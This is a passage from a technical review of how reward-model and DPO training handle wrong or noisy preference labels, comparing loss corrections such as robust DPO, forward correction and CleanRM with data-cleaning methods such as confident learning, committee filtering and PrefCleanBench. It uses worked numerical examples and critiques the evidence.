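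Correcting the loss does not restore the information that the flips destroyed. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of policies, the reward lost relative to the best policy is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. The number of pairs needed for a given guarantee therefore grows as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, just as it does when counting votes on a nearly even pair. In tests on IMDb film reviews and Anthropic's dialogues, with flips added, they report that robust DPO held up better than plain DPO and DPO with label smoothing.

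The theory assumes that developers know the flip rate $\varepsilon$. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. The held-out labels can themselves be noisy if the flips are uniform. A model with a true accuracy of $a$ matches a share $(1-2\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon$ of the recorded labels, so the more accurate model still scores higher.

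### A loss with no lower bound

The corrected loss on a single pair falls without limit as the margin $m$ grows. Its gradient has the same form as for label smoothing, $\sigma(m) - t$, but the target $t$ is now $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or 1.125 at a flip rate of 10%. The predicted probability $\sigma(m)$ can't exceed 1, so the gradient always pushes the margin wider. Ordinary hard labels also widen the margin forever, but their gradient shrinks towards zero, and its size is only 0.007 at a margin of 5. The corrected loss's gradient has a size of 0.132 at that margin and never drops below 0.125.

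Over many pairs that share a pattern, this extra force corrects for the wrong labels. If 10 of 100 such pairs are mislabelled, the extra push from those 10 cancels the extra push from 10 of the correctly labelled pairs. The other 80 add 80 × 0.125 = 10 to the force on the shared pattern, which is exactly the amount the wrong labels had taken away. But if a phrase occurs in only one pair and that pair is mislabelled, no other pairs balance the extra force. The correction then adds to the force that makes the network memorise the mistake, and keeps pushing after the network has memorised it. An unbiased loss can therefore increase memorisation unless something else limits the model.

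The corrected loss for a pair may have no minimum even when the pair has several labels. This happens when all the labels agree. If everyone prefers the same response and each label has a 10% chance of being flipped, ten labels will all agree 35% of the time.

The correction makes the loss on each pair more variable. In the example with a margin of 5, the average loss is 0.007 but its standard deviation is 1.9. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the model's scores are bounded, and show that the variance is then bounded too. Their theorem covers policies that apply one weight to each of a fixed list of features, so the pairs can greatly outnumber the weights. The loss itself doesn't limit the scores, so a large network needs early stopping or some other restraint to keep them bounded.

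*Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) points out that Natarajan's correction can also turn a convex loss into a non-convex one, which is harder to minimise. The logistic loss stays convex because the correction only subtracts a straight line from it.

Overestimating the flip rate is more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose 82% of many votes favour a response and the true flip rate is 10%. A developer who assumes 5% gets a corrected probability of 86% instead of 90%, a modest error. One who assumes 20% gets a corrected probability of 103%, so the margin on this pair grows without limit, however many votes there are.

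The correction also works less well on rare examples. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) compares it with memorising the noisy labels. The correction very probably helps on examples that appear often, but there is a substantial chance that it does worse on examples that appear only a few times. Suppose 30% of labels flip and an example has three labels. Exactly two of them will be wrong 19% of the time. In that case, a model that memorises the labels gives the wrong answer a probability of 67%, and the correction raises this to 92%. With a thousand labels, about 300 would be wrong, and the correction would bring the probability of the wrong answer close to zero. Most preference pairs have only one label, so a reward model depends on similar pairs in place of repeated labels.

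### Error rates that differ from pair to pair

A single flip rate can describe misclicks, but annotators guess more often when two responses are close in quality. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) analyses noise that varies from example to example. It notes that the closest earlier theory covered only a single noise rate or one rate per class.

*When Human Preferences Flip* brings this idea to preference data. It gives pair $i$ its own flip rate $\varepsilon_i$ and uses the loss

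$$-\log\bigl[(1-\varepsilon_i)\,\sigma(m_i) + \varepsilon_i\,\sigma(-m_i)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the probability of the recorded label after accounting for flips. This approach, called forward correction, adjusts the prediction and leaves the loss function unchanged. Chowdhury and colleagues considered it for a single flip rate and rejected it because the corrected loss, averaged over noisy labels, differs from the loss on clean labels. However, with the correct flip rates and unlimited data, the same preference probabilities minimize both losses. *When Human Preferences Flip* derives this from a theorem in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*.

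The two corrections treat individual labels very differently. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin up at a flip rate of 10%.

| Margin of the recorded choice | Ordinary | Label smoothing | Robust DPO | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.893 | 1.118 | 0.050 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.781 | 1.006 | 0.430 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.625 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.019 | 0.244 | 0.104 |
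| 5 | 0.007 | −0.093 | 0.132 | 0.006 |

When a label strongly contradicts the model, forward correction gives it almost no weight, while robust DPO makes a larger update towards it than ordinary training does. Forward correction therefore slows the memorisation of isolated mistakes, but it treats sincere minority votes the same way as misclicks. Under forward correction, a pair with a flip rate of 0.5 has no effect, and above 0.5 the loss pushes the model towards the rejected response.

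A logistic regression estimates the flip rates from the average and difference, across the two responses, of three quantities: length, the policy's log-probability and the policy's DPO score. None of these features depends on which response the annotator chose. Training first fits the flip rates using an early version of the policy, before it has memorised many mistakes, and then alternates between updating the policy and updating the rates. In one test with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 98.6% with this first stage and 85.0% without it.

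The main experiments used UltraFeedback and HH_Golden, a dataset whose chosen responses are much better than its rejected ones. The table shows accuracy on UltraFeedback for Pythia-1B, a small language model.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO | Pair-specific rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
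| 30% | 55.4% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

On HH_Golden, the new method stayed above 98% throughout, while plain DPO fell from 98.9% to 58.6%. With Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and 40% of labels flipped, the new method reached 78.9%, compared with 66.6% for the best of five alternatives.

Accuracy was oddly higher with 40% of labels flipped than with 10%, perhaps because of how the researchers created the flips. They computed a flip probability for each pair from the kinds of features their method uses, then flipped every pair whose probability exceeded 0.8. The errors therefore followed a fixed rule that a regression could learn. The researchers gave the regression only the length features to make the task harder, but its estimates still tracked the true flips closely. Human errors such as misclicks and guesses are unlikely to be so predictable.

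The first row is more relevant to ordinary data because it has no added label flips. There the method gained nearly five points over DPO and 2.3 over the best alternative. But in direct comparisons of the trained models' responses, it did no better than DPO, with win rates of 66.9% and 67.0% respectively. In addition, UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model, and the test set left out close pairs.

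Robust DPO did well at low flip rates but fell below plain DPO in three of four tests when 40% of labels were flipped. If its assumed flip rate was also 40%, the constant part of its gradient weight was 2, so every pair had a weight between 2 and 3, however well the model already fitted it. Weighting pairs this evenly is a poor basis for learning when some kinds of pair are nearly all mislabelled and others nearly all correct.

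### Calibrating error rates with a few clean labels

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate the error rates. The method applies to single responses that users have marked as good or bad, for example by clicking a like button, and the paper leaves pairs to future work. Each response $x$ has two error rates. The first, $\mu(x)$, is the chance that a user marks $x$ as bad when it is good, and the second, $\nu(x)$, is the chance that a user marks $x$ as good when it is bad.

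With two rates, the loss can correct errors that mostly go in one direction, which averaging cannot do. In an earlier example, 60% of people preferred the shorter answer, but annotators mislabelled 30% of the votes for it as votes for the longer one, leaving it with 42%. If votes for the shorter answer are the "good" labels, then $\mu = 0.3$ and $\nu = 0$, and the true share is 0.42 / 0.7 = 60%, but the rates are hard to find.

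CleanRM trains a small network to estimate both rates from a language model's representation of the prompt and response. It then converts each recorded label $r$, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, into a recovered preference:

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \nu(x)}{1 - \mu(x) - \nu(x)}$$

With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\nu = 0.3$, a label of 1 becomes 1.17 and a label of 0 becomes −0.5. These corrected values make sense only when averaged. A good response gets a label of 1 nine times in ten, so its corrected labels average 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 1. A bad response gets a label of 1 three times in ten, so its corrected labels average 0.

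The next step uses optimal transport to compare the recovered preferences with the clean labels. Optimal transport measures how different two collections are by the least movement needed to turn one into the other. Imagine one collection as heaps of sand and the other as holes of the same total volume. A transport plan specifies how much sand goes from each heap to each hole, and its total movement is the sum of each amount times the distance it travels. The Wasserstein discrepancy is the smallest total movement among plans that empty every heap and fill every hole.

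CleanRM matches noisy responses, with their recovered preferences, to clean responses, with their trusted labels. The cost of a match is the distance between the two texts' representations plus the difference between their preference values. Suppose the noisy set contains a recipe with a recovered preference of 1 and some legal advice at −0.2, while the clean set has a recipe labelled 1 and legal advice labelled 0. Let the distance be 0.1 within a topic and 0.8 across topics. Matching by topic costs 0.1 for the recipes and 0.3 for the legal advice, an average of 0.2. Matching across topics costs 1.8 for the noisy recipe and 2.0 for the noisy legal advice. The lowest-cost plan therefore matches each noisy response with clean responses on similar subjects, and the network adjusts its error rates to lower the total cost.

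Finally, the reward model trains on all the noisy labels with a corrected loss. If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ are its ordinary losses for labels of 1 and 0, the corrected versions are

$$\tilde\ell_1 = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1 - \mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu}, \qquad \tilde\ell_0 = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\ell_0 - \nu\,\ell_1}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

When the two rates are equal, this is the same correction as in robust DPO.

The calibration step appears to have a gap, because the matching cost, as the paper defines it, is lowest when both estimated error rates are zero, whatever the true rates are. A recovered preference is at least 1 for a response marked good and at most 0 for one marked bad, so raising the estimated rates can only move it further from both possible clean labels. The convergence proof avoids this problem by replacing each label with its average over many hypothetical labels. The algorithm also rescales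 costs within each batch, which may keep the rates from falling to zero, but the proof does not cover that step. The rates evidently did not fall to zero in the experiments, because CleanRM would then have been the same as ordinary training.

Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They converted each dataset's ratings into good and bad labels, kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest, with probabilities based on a reward model's predictions. They compared CleanRM with 20 other methods. TrainRef, which also uses clean labels, was the strongest of these. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in clean test labels that a model explains. A model that always predicts the average label scores 0.

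| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One rate for all responses, corrected loss | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Response-specific rates, forward correction | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating a separate error rate for each response helped more than the choice of correction, but the unbiased loss also beat forward correction on all three datasets. This goes against the concern about unbounded losses, though training stopped after 30 epochs without improvement on validation data, which limits how far isolated labels can push the scores. Training also started from an existing reward model, which may already have captured much of the information in the clean labels.

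Ten of the 20 alternatives had a lower mean absolute error than CleanRM on HelpSteer. This may matter little, because mean absolute error favours overconfident predictions when the labels are 0 or 1. If 80% of similar responses are good, predicting 0.8 for each gives a mean absolute error of 0.32, while predicting 1 gives 0.20.

The method needs few clean labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, $R^2$ stayed above 0.80 when the team used only a fifth of the clean set (1% of the training data) and flipped 20% of the other labels. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B with each reward model and had another language model judge whether its answers to toxic requests were safe. The judge rated 29% of the answers safe with the ordinary reward model, 44% with TrainRef's and 52% with CleanRM's.

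### Matching only part of the data

SelectiveRM, from an overlapping team, needs no clean labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, match the recorded labels with the reward model's own predictions. As in CleanRM, a match is penalised more if the texts are dissimilar or the preference values differ. Ordinary optimal transport must match every label, including the wrong ones, so training would pull the model towards them. SelectiveRM matches only a share $\kappa$ of the data and leaves out the labels with the highest penalties.

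Suppose nine of ten nearly identical answers are labelled "good" and one is labelled "bad", and the model predicts "good" for all ten. The "bad" label has a high loss, so the method excludes it when $\kappa = 0.9$. The method selects again at the next update, when the model's predictions have changed, so an excluded label can return, unlike one that developers delete before training.

The best value of $\kappa$ in the experiments was roughly one minus the noise rate. Developers therefore still need a good estimate of the overall noise rate, but they don't have to estimate an error rate for each response.

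The team used the same three datasets and flipped training labels in a way that depended on the example. SelectiveRM had the highest $R^2$ of 17 methods on each dataset.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Best alternative | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| Every label matched | 0.259 | 0.413 | 0.710 |
| Partial matching, text similarity ignored | 0.279 | 0.450 | 0.751 |
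| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

Most of the gain comes from leaving labels out, and comparing the texts adds a little more. Policies trained on the scores improved less than the reward models. On the HarmBench test of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B's safety score rose from 0.727 with ordinary training to 0.745. In the later CleanRM experiments, which used different noise, SelectiveRM's $R^2$ on the three datasets was 0.286, 0.458 and 0.769, slightly below TrainRef's on each.

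The theoretical guarantee covers only the examples the method keeps, not the kinds of response whose labels it discards. An unusual response has no close neighbours, and the closest match for its label is often the model's own prediction for that response. If that prediction is wrong, the method may discard the only label that could correct it.

The researchers acknowledge that SelectiveRM relies on clean labels being more consistent with similar examples than noisy ones are. They describe the exception as an adversarial case in which noise resembles a systematic pattern, but annotators' ordinary habits can produce the same result. If most annotators mark long answers as good regardless of their content, a careful annotator's label marking one as bad will be the hardest to match.

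### What the labels alone cannot reveal

It is generally impossible to tell from noisy labels alone how many of them are wrong. Suppose 70% of many recorded votes on a pair favour A. This could be because 70% of people prefer A and no labels are wrong, because 75% prefer A and 10% of labels were flipped, or because everyone prefers A and 30% were flipped. Collecting more votes would make the 70% estimate more precise but wouldn't help choose between these explanations. This is called an identifiability problem, and it is why CleanRM uses clean labels.

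If the flip rate is the same for every pair, the clearest pairs set an upper limit on it. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* shows that an error rate cannot exceed the share of opposite labels on any example. If only 4% of the votes on one pair went to the weaker response, a uniform flip rate could not be above 4%. If each pair has its own flip rate, those votes limit only the rate for that pair, and most pairs have a single vote, which is too few to set a useful limit.

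*When Human Preferences Flip* gets around the problem by assuming that label flips depend on a few measurable features. Its proof that the estimated flip rates converge also assumes that the model already predicts the true preferences, in which case no correction would be needed. If annotators choose longer answers, the labels cannot show whether they value the extra detail or mistake length for quality. In a flip model based on length, the assumptions determine how much of this pattern counts as preference and how much as error.

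Clean labels narrow the range of possible error rates but may not determine them. If 80% of clean labels on some type of response are good, compared with 60% of noisy ones, the difference could be explained by $\mu = 0.25$ and $\nu = 0$, or by $\mu = 0.3$ and $\nu = 0.2$. Each rate could be estimated if the same responses had both clean and noisy labels, but CleanRM's clean and noisy sets do not overlap. Its proof considers truly good and truly bad responses separately, although the noisy data do not show which are which.

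The clean labels also have to be right. In the experiments they were the datasets' original ratings, which for UltraFeedback came from GPT-4. Real auditors may share some of the crowd's biases. If 60% of people prefer the shorter answer, but the crowd picks it 42% of the time and the auditors pick it 50% of the time, calibration can raise the estimate to 50% at best.

CleanRM and SelectiveRM also assume that each response has one true label. A case study in the CleanRM paper compares a reply that offers concrete help with one that offers empathy and reassurance. Pan and colleagues call both replies appropriate but treat the practical one as the true preference and votes for the other as noise. If 70% of annotators choose the practical reply and the method estimates an error rate of 30%, the corrected loss trains the reward model as if everyone had chosen it. Robust DPO and the pair-specific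 loss allow the true preference to be divided, but anyone using them needs some outside reason to decide how much of the 30% is error.

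## The view that wrong labels should be found and removed

To clean a dataset, developers try to determine which labels are wrong, whereas a corrected loss needs an estimate of how often labels are wrong. Before the final training run, developers identify suspect labels, usually by comparing them with the predictions of other models, and then remove the affected pairs, reverse their labels or replace them with soft labels. SelectiveRM, from Pan and colleagues, does something similar during training.

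### How surprising a label must be before it is probably wrong

People sometimes sincerely choose the lower-scored response. Suppose annotators reverse each label with probability $\varepsilon$, and a reward model that correctly predicts their intended choices gives the recorded choice a margin of $m$. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the label is what the annotator intended is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\,\bigl(1-\sigma(m)\bigr)}$$

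With a flip rate of 10%, a label with a margin of −1 still has a 77% chance of being the one the annotator intended. That chance drops below one half only when the margin is below −2.2, where the model assigns the recorded choice a probability of less than 10%. Flagging every pair with a negative margin therefore flags many intended labels along with the mistakes.

Statisticians call this kind of probability a posterior, and it can serve as a soft label. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses posterior label correction in preference training without relabelling the dataset beforehand. Its experiments add errors by swapping the responses in up to 30% of pairs, chosen at random, though real mistakes are probably less evenly spread.

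### Confident learning

The best-known general method for finding wrong labels is confident learning, which *Confident Learning* (2019) introduced for classifiers. It counts how often a model confidently predicts one class for an example with a different recorded label. The predictions must come from a model that did not train on that example, because a model that has memorised a mistake will reproduce it. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) explains that the original method does this with four-fold cross-validation. Developers split the data into four parts, train a model on three of them, and use it to make predictions for the fourth.

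Suppose annotators compare a longer and a shorter answer to each of ten prompts.

| Recorded winner | Predicted probability that the longer answer is better | Confidently longer | Confidently shorter | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer (6 pairs) | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Shorter (4 pairs) | 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Each class's threshold is the average probability the model gives that class on examples with that label. For "longer", the threshold is the average of the first row, 0.67. For "shorter", it is the average of 0.1, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, which is 0.55. A label is suspect if the model's probability for the other class reaches that class's threshold, which happens for one example in each row.

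The counts also give estimates of two error rates, which a corrected loss could use. Scaling each row up to its full number of labels turns the first row into 4.8 and 1.2 and leaves the second at 1 and 3, so an estimated 2.2 of the ten labels are wrong. Annotators recorded about 29% of the wins for shorter answers as wins for longer ones, and about 17% of the wins for longer answers as wins for shorter ones.

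*Confident Learning* proves that the counts are exact if the model's predictions are ideal and correct labels are common enough in every class. The method relies more on the order of the predicted probabilities than on their exact values. But it assumes that every example has one true class, which describes many preference pairs poorly. In most datasets the order of the two responses is arbitrary, so both thresholds equal the average predicted probability of the recorded choice. If that average is 0.7, the method flags every label with a predicted probability below 0.3. If 10% of labels are flipped, three-quarters of the labels at exactly that cutoff would be sincere choices.

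### Preference strength

In *Secrets of RLHF*, Wang and colleagues developed a similar test for reward models. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's dialogues, shuffling the training order each time, and averaged each pair's margin across the models to get its preference strength. When one user asked how to study for a test efficiently, the annotator chose the reply "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice, and the pair's strength was −5.86. At the other extreme, a pair in which the annotator chose a refusal to give out a singer's home address over a reply that offered it had a strength of 9.16.

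About 25% of the training pairs had a negative strength. The ten models had trained on these same pairs, so they may have memorised other wrong labels and given them positive margins, which would hide those mistakes.

As a check, the team had GPT-4 label the validation set and sorted its pairs by strength into groups of 500. GPT-4's labels matched 95.6% of the original labels in the group with the highest strength, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 16.4% in the group with the lowest. This supports the method at the extremes, but it does not show that most of the labels below zero are wrong, because many of those pairs lie close to zero, where GPT-4's labels matched the originals only about half the time.

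Next, the team divided the training data into ten equal parts by strength and trained a separate reward model on each.

| Pairs, from weakest to strongest | Accuracy on the validation set |
|---|---|
| First 20% | Worse than chance |
| Next 20% | About 50% |
| Remaining 60% | Well above chance |

Reversing the labels in the weakest 20% of pairs made those pairs about as useful as ordinary ones. This is not conclusive evidence that the labels were mistakes, because the method selects pairs that contradict the general pattern. A model trained only on such pairs will learn the opposite pattern, whether the labels are mistakes or a minority's consistent choices. GPT-4's labels are better evidence because they do not depend on the ten models.

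When a reward model trained on only the strongest 10% of pairs, its training loss quickly approached zero while its validation loss rose. The researchers suspected that it was learning superficial patterns. Soft labels slowed the overfitting and improved accuracy, particularly when combined with a loss term designed to widen the margins on stronger pairs.

### Softening every label

The same group later combined these steps in one loss. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) replace each label with the probability $\sigma(\hat\mu)$, where $\hat\mu$ is the pair's preference strength. The targets become 0.003 for the study question, 0.501 for the pair about running routines and 0.9999 for the singer's address. This reverses the first label almost completely, treats the second as a tie and keeps the third.

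With these targets, the new reward model learns to copy the ensemble's average margins, and each annotator's choice affects it only through the ten earlier models. If those models share a mistake, the new one will learn it too.

The team trained Llama-2-7B policies with the resulting scores and had GPT-4-turbo compare their answers with those of an ordinary RLHF policy on 100 harmful prompts and 100 requests for help. The soft-label policy won 69 comparisons and lost 7 on harmful prompts, and won 24 and lost 16 on requests for help. Reversing the weakest labels instead gave 66 wins and 10 losses on harmful prompts but 20 of each on requests for help, so almost all the benefit was on harmful prompts.

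The ordinary reward model reached a higher peak accuracy on the original validation labels than the models trained on cleaned data, but lost this advantage on labels that GPT-4 had checked. Wang and colleagues concluded that it had fitted noise. It could instead have learned a preference of the annotators that GPT-4's checks did not reflect, and these results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

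### Removing near-ties instead

A filter can also remove guessed labels but leave mistaken ones. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) train a reward model on all the data and keep the pairs with the largest absolute difference in score. The sign of the difference has no effect, so this filter would drop the pair about running routines but keep the pair in which "That's a tough one" was labeled the better answer.

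Lin and colleagues' theoretical argument compares the loss from a pair's single label with the average loss from asking many people. If a share $p$ of people would make the recorded choice, the two losses differ by $(1-p)|m|$. They average the square of this difference over the dataset as though $p$ and $m$ were unrelated, and conclude that near-ties do the most damage. But for an individual near-tie, $m$ is close to zero, so the difference is too. Comparing gradients gives a better argument for the filter. The gradient from one label differs from the average gradient over many people by $1-p$, which is 0.5 for a tie and 0.05 when the model correctly predicts a margin of 3.

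The experiments used Anthropic's dialogues, and GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the chosen responses in the test set. The filtered and random columns show each method's best result across several dataset sizes.

| Policy | All pairs | Random subset | Widest score differences | Share kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
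| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

Choosing the best of several sizes exaggerates the gains. Mistral improved by 4.5 points even with random removal, which cannot improve the quality of the labels. The filter still beat random removal by 6 to 9 points on all three models, and it raised the win rate of a DPO policy from 66.8% to 73.6%. It had little effect on the reward models' accuracy. It raised what the paper calls calibrated accuracy, but this is the average probability the model assigns to the recorded choice, so it rises whenever margins widen.

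### A committee of reward models

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) checked Anthropic's labels with eight publicly available reward models, because a single model trained on faulty data may learn its faults. They counted a model as agreeing with the annotator if it scored the annotator's preferred response higher. All eight models agreed with the annotator on 37.1% of pairs, four to seven on 37.2%, one to three on 18.7%, and none on 7.1%.

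To find out what caused the disagreements, the researchers sampled 40 pairs from each of these four groups. Three annotators judged every pair and explained their answers. They could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". The researchers identified six sources of unreliable feedback. The table shows how common each was among labels that both the committee and the new annotators rejected, among pairs with two bad responses, and among pairs that divided the annotators.

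| Source | Rejected by all eight models | Both responses bad | Annotators divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective request | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both | 9% | 36% | 4% |

People differ in criteria when, for example, one wants an immediate answer and another appreciates a follow-up question. They differ in thresholds when they notice the same flaw but disagree about how serious it is. Reversing a label makes sense only for the first source in the table. The 64% comes from a sample of at most 40 pairs, so it is a rough estimate.

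Yeh and colleagues used these findings to decide how to handle each group. Their method reverses labels that match none of the eight models' choices, removes harmlessness pairs whose labels match only one to three, and keeps everything else. They trained Llama3-8B with DPO and scored its responses with a separate gold reward model.

| Treatment of Anthropic's dialogues | Average gold reward |
|---|---|
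| Original data | 5.30 |
| Remove labels with no support | 5.49 |
| Reverse labels with no support | 6.00 |
| Remove labels with zero to three votes | 7.14 |
| Reverse labels with zero to three votes | 7.40 |
| Separate treatment for each group | 7.32 |

The tailored method did slightly worse than reversing every label with three votes or fewer. The clearest mistakes were among the labels with no votes, but removing those labels added only 0.19 to the reward. Removing the contested labels as well added another 1.65, so correcting obvious mistakes explains little of the gain.

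### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) provides the most systematic comparison, using its PrefCleanBench benchmark to test 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. For each cleaned dataset, Yeh and Li trained Llama3-8B to imitate the chosen responses, then trained it on the pairs with DPO. A gold reward model scored the answers. The study used a committee of six reward models that had done well on RewardBench.

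| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority of committee rejects: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of committee rejects: reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Whole committee rejects: remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Whole committee rejects: reverse | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
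| GPT-4o rejects: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o rejects: reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Lowest preference strength: remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Lowest preference strength: reverse | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Keep 6,000 complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Across 13 methods and four datasets, cleaning raised the gold reward in 22 of 52 comparisons, so a poorly chosen method was more likely to lower the reward than raise it. Only one method, removing the labels that a majority of the committee rejected, did better than the original data on all four datasets.

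The method in the last row of the table is a useful control because it selects data without checking any labels. It kept the 6,000 prompts to which another model assigned the most topic tags, less than 4% of Anthropic's training set, and still raised the reward from 6.00 to 6.72. Some of the benefit of cleaning may therefore come from better prompts or from training on a different amount of data.

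Yeh and Li recommend removing 20–30% of pairs, but the best amount varied between datasets. When they removed the pairs with the lowest preference strength from Anthropic's data, the reward was highest at 30%. On UltraFeedback, removing 10% lowered the reward from 4.11 to 3.99, and it kept falling to 3.73 at 40%.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the labels that all six models rejected cut the reward from 6.32 to 3.27, but removing the larger set that a majority rejected, which includes all of those labels, raised it to 8.48. This reversal is hard to explain, and the paper does not discuss it. Its table also gives no error ranges, so a single large change on this dataset deserves some caution.

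### Why removing pairs is safer than reversing them

The benchmark tested five ways of identifying suspect pairs, each with both removal and reversal. Removal gave a higher reward in 16 of the 20 comparisons. One reason is that when a correct label is flagged by mistake, removing it only loses a vote for the better response, while reversing it also adds a vote for the worse one.

This cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose a method flags 100 pairs and 60 of them have wrong labels. Leaving the labels alone gives the worse responses a lead of 20 votes, reversing them gives the better responses a lead of 20, and removing them gives neither a lead. If only 40 labels are wrong, leaving them alone is the best choice and reversing them is the worst. Removal always comes second in this calculation, yet removing the labels rejected by a majority came first on all four datasets.

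Pairs with two bad responses can explain the difference. If both responses help someone cheat in an exam, reversing the label still teaches the policy to favour a harmful answer. In this experiment, the reversal also made the policy imitate a different harmful answer in the first stage of training. Removing the pair avoids both problems. Yeh and Li inspected 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings, vague questions and requests for product descriptions without any product data. Some of the flagged labels were correct.

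They also suggest that a committee removes bad pairs more reliably than a single judge, because its members' votes on such pairs are mixed. But if the votes are independent guesses, the committee removes fewer of these pairs. A single judge that guesses removes half of them, while a committee that needs at least four of its six models to reject the label removes only 34%. The committee's advantage must come from something else, such as better judgement on pairs that do have a right answer.

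Reversal can work when almost all the flagged labels are mistakes. On Anthropic's dialogues, reversing unanimously rejected labels beat removing them in both studies (6.00 to 5.49 and 6.84 to 6.28). This fits the finding that labelling mistakes were the main problem in that group. But on PKU-SafeRLHF the same treatment halved the reward, so unanimous rejection alone does not justify reversing a label.

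### Other models and training algorithms

Part of the best method's lead over the other 12 may be due to luck. Yeh and Li tested whether the result held for seven other algorithms by using each to train Llama3-8B on the majority-removal data. Cleaning raised the gold reward in 26 of 28 comparisons. The larger of the two exceptions was CPO on HelpSteer2, where the reward fell from 6.92 to 4.31.

One of the seven algorithms was robust DPO, which corrects the loss for an assumed rate of flipped labels. Cleaning increased its reward on every dataset, and on Anthropic's dialogues the reward rose from 4.24 to 5.39. On the original data, robust DPO did worse than plain DPO in all four cases. The correction therefore did not make cleaning unnecessary, although a different assumed flip rate might have changed the result.

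Results for other base models depended on the dataset. With DPO, majority removal helped all five models on Anthropic's dialogues and PKU-SafeRLHF, often by more than a point. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, it helped in only five of ten cases, and most of the changes were small. Each HelpSteer2 pair had several annotators, so the dataset may have contained fewer mistakes to remove.

### When reward models choose the data and judge the result

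The main objection to this evidence is that it is circular. The experiments use reward models to choose which labels to remove, and another reward model to test whether the resulting policy is better. If these models share biases, removing labels that conflict with those biases will look like an improvement.

Suppose annotators compare a concise and a long answer to each of 100 prompts, and prefer the concise answer in 60 cases. If the reward models in the committee score longer answers higher, they will reject those 60 labels and keep the other 40. A policy trained on the remaining pairs will write long answers. If the gold reward model also scores longer answers higher, the measured reward will rise even though the policy has moved away from what annotators preferred in most cases.

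A committee helps only if its members make different mistakes. If eight independent models were each right 80% of the time, all eight would reject a correct label about once in 390,000 pairs. But according to the appendix of Yeh and colleagues' paper, at least six of their eight models had trained on UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from GPT-4. At least five had trained on Anthropic's dialogues, the dataset the committee was checking. Training on the same sources can give the models shared biases, and a model that has memorised one of Anthropic's wrong labels will vote to keep it.

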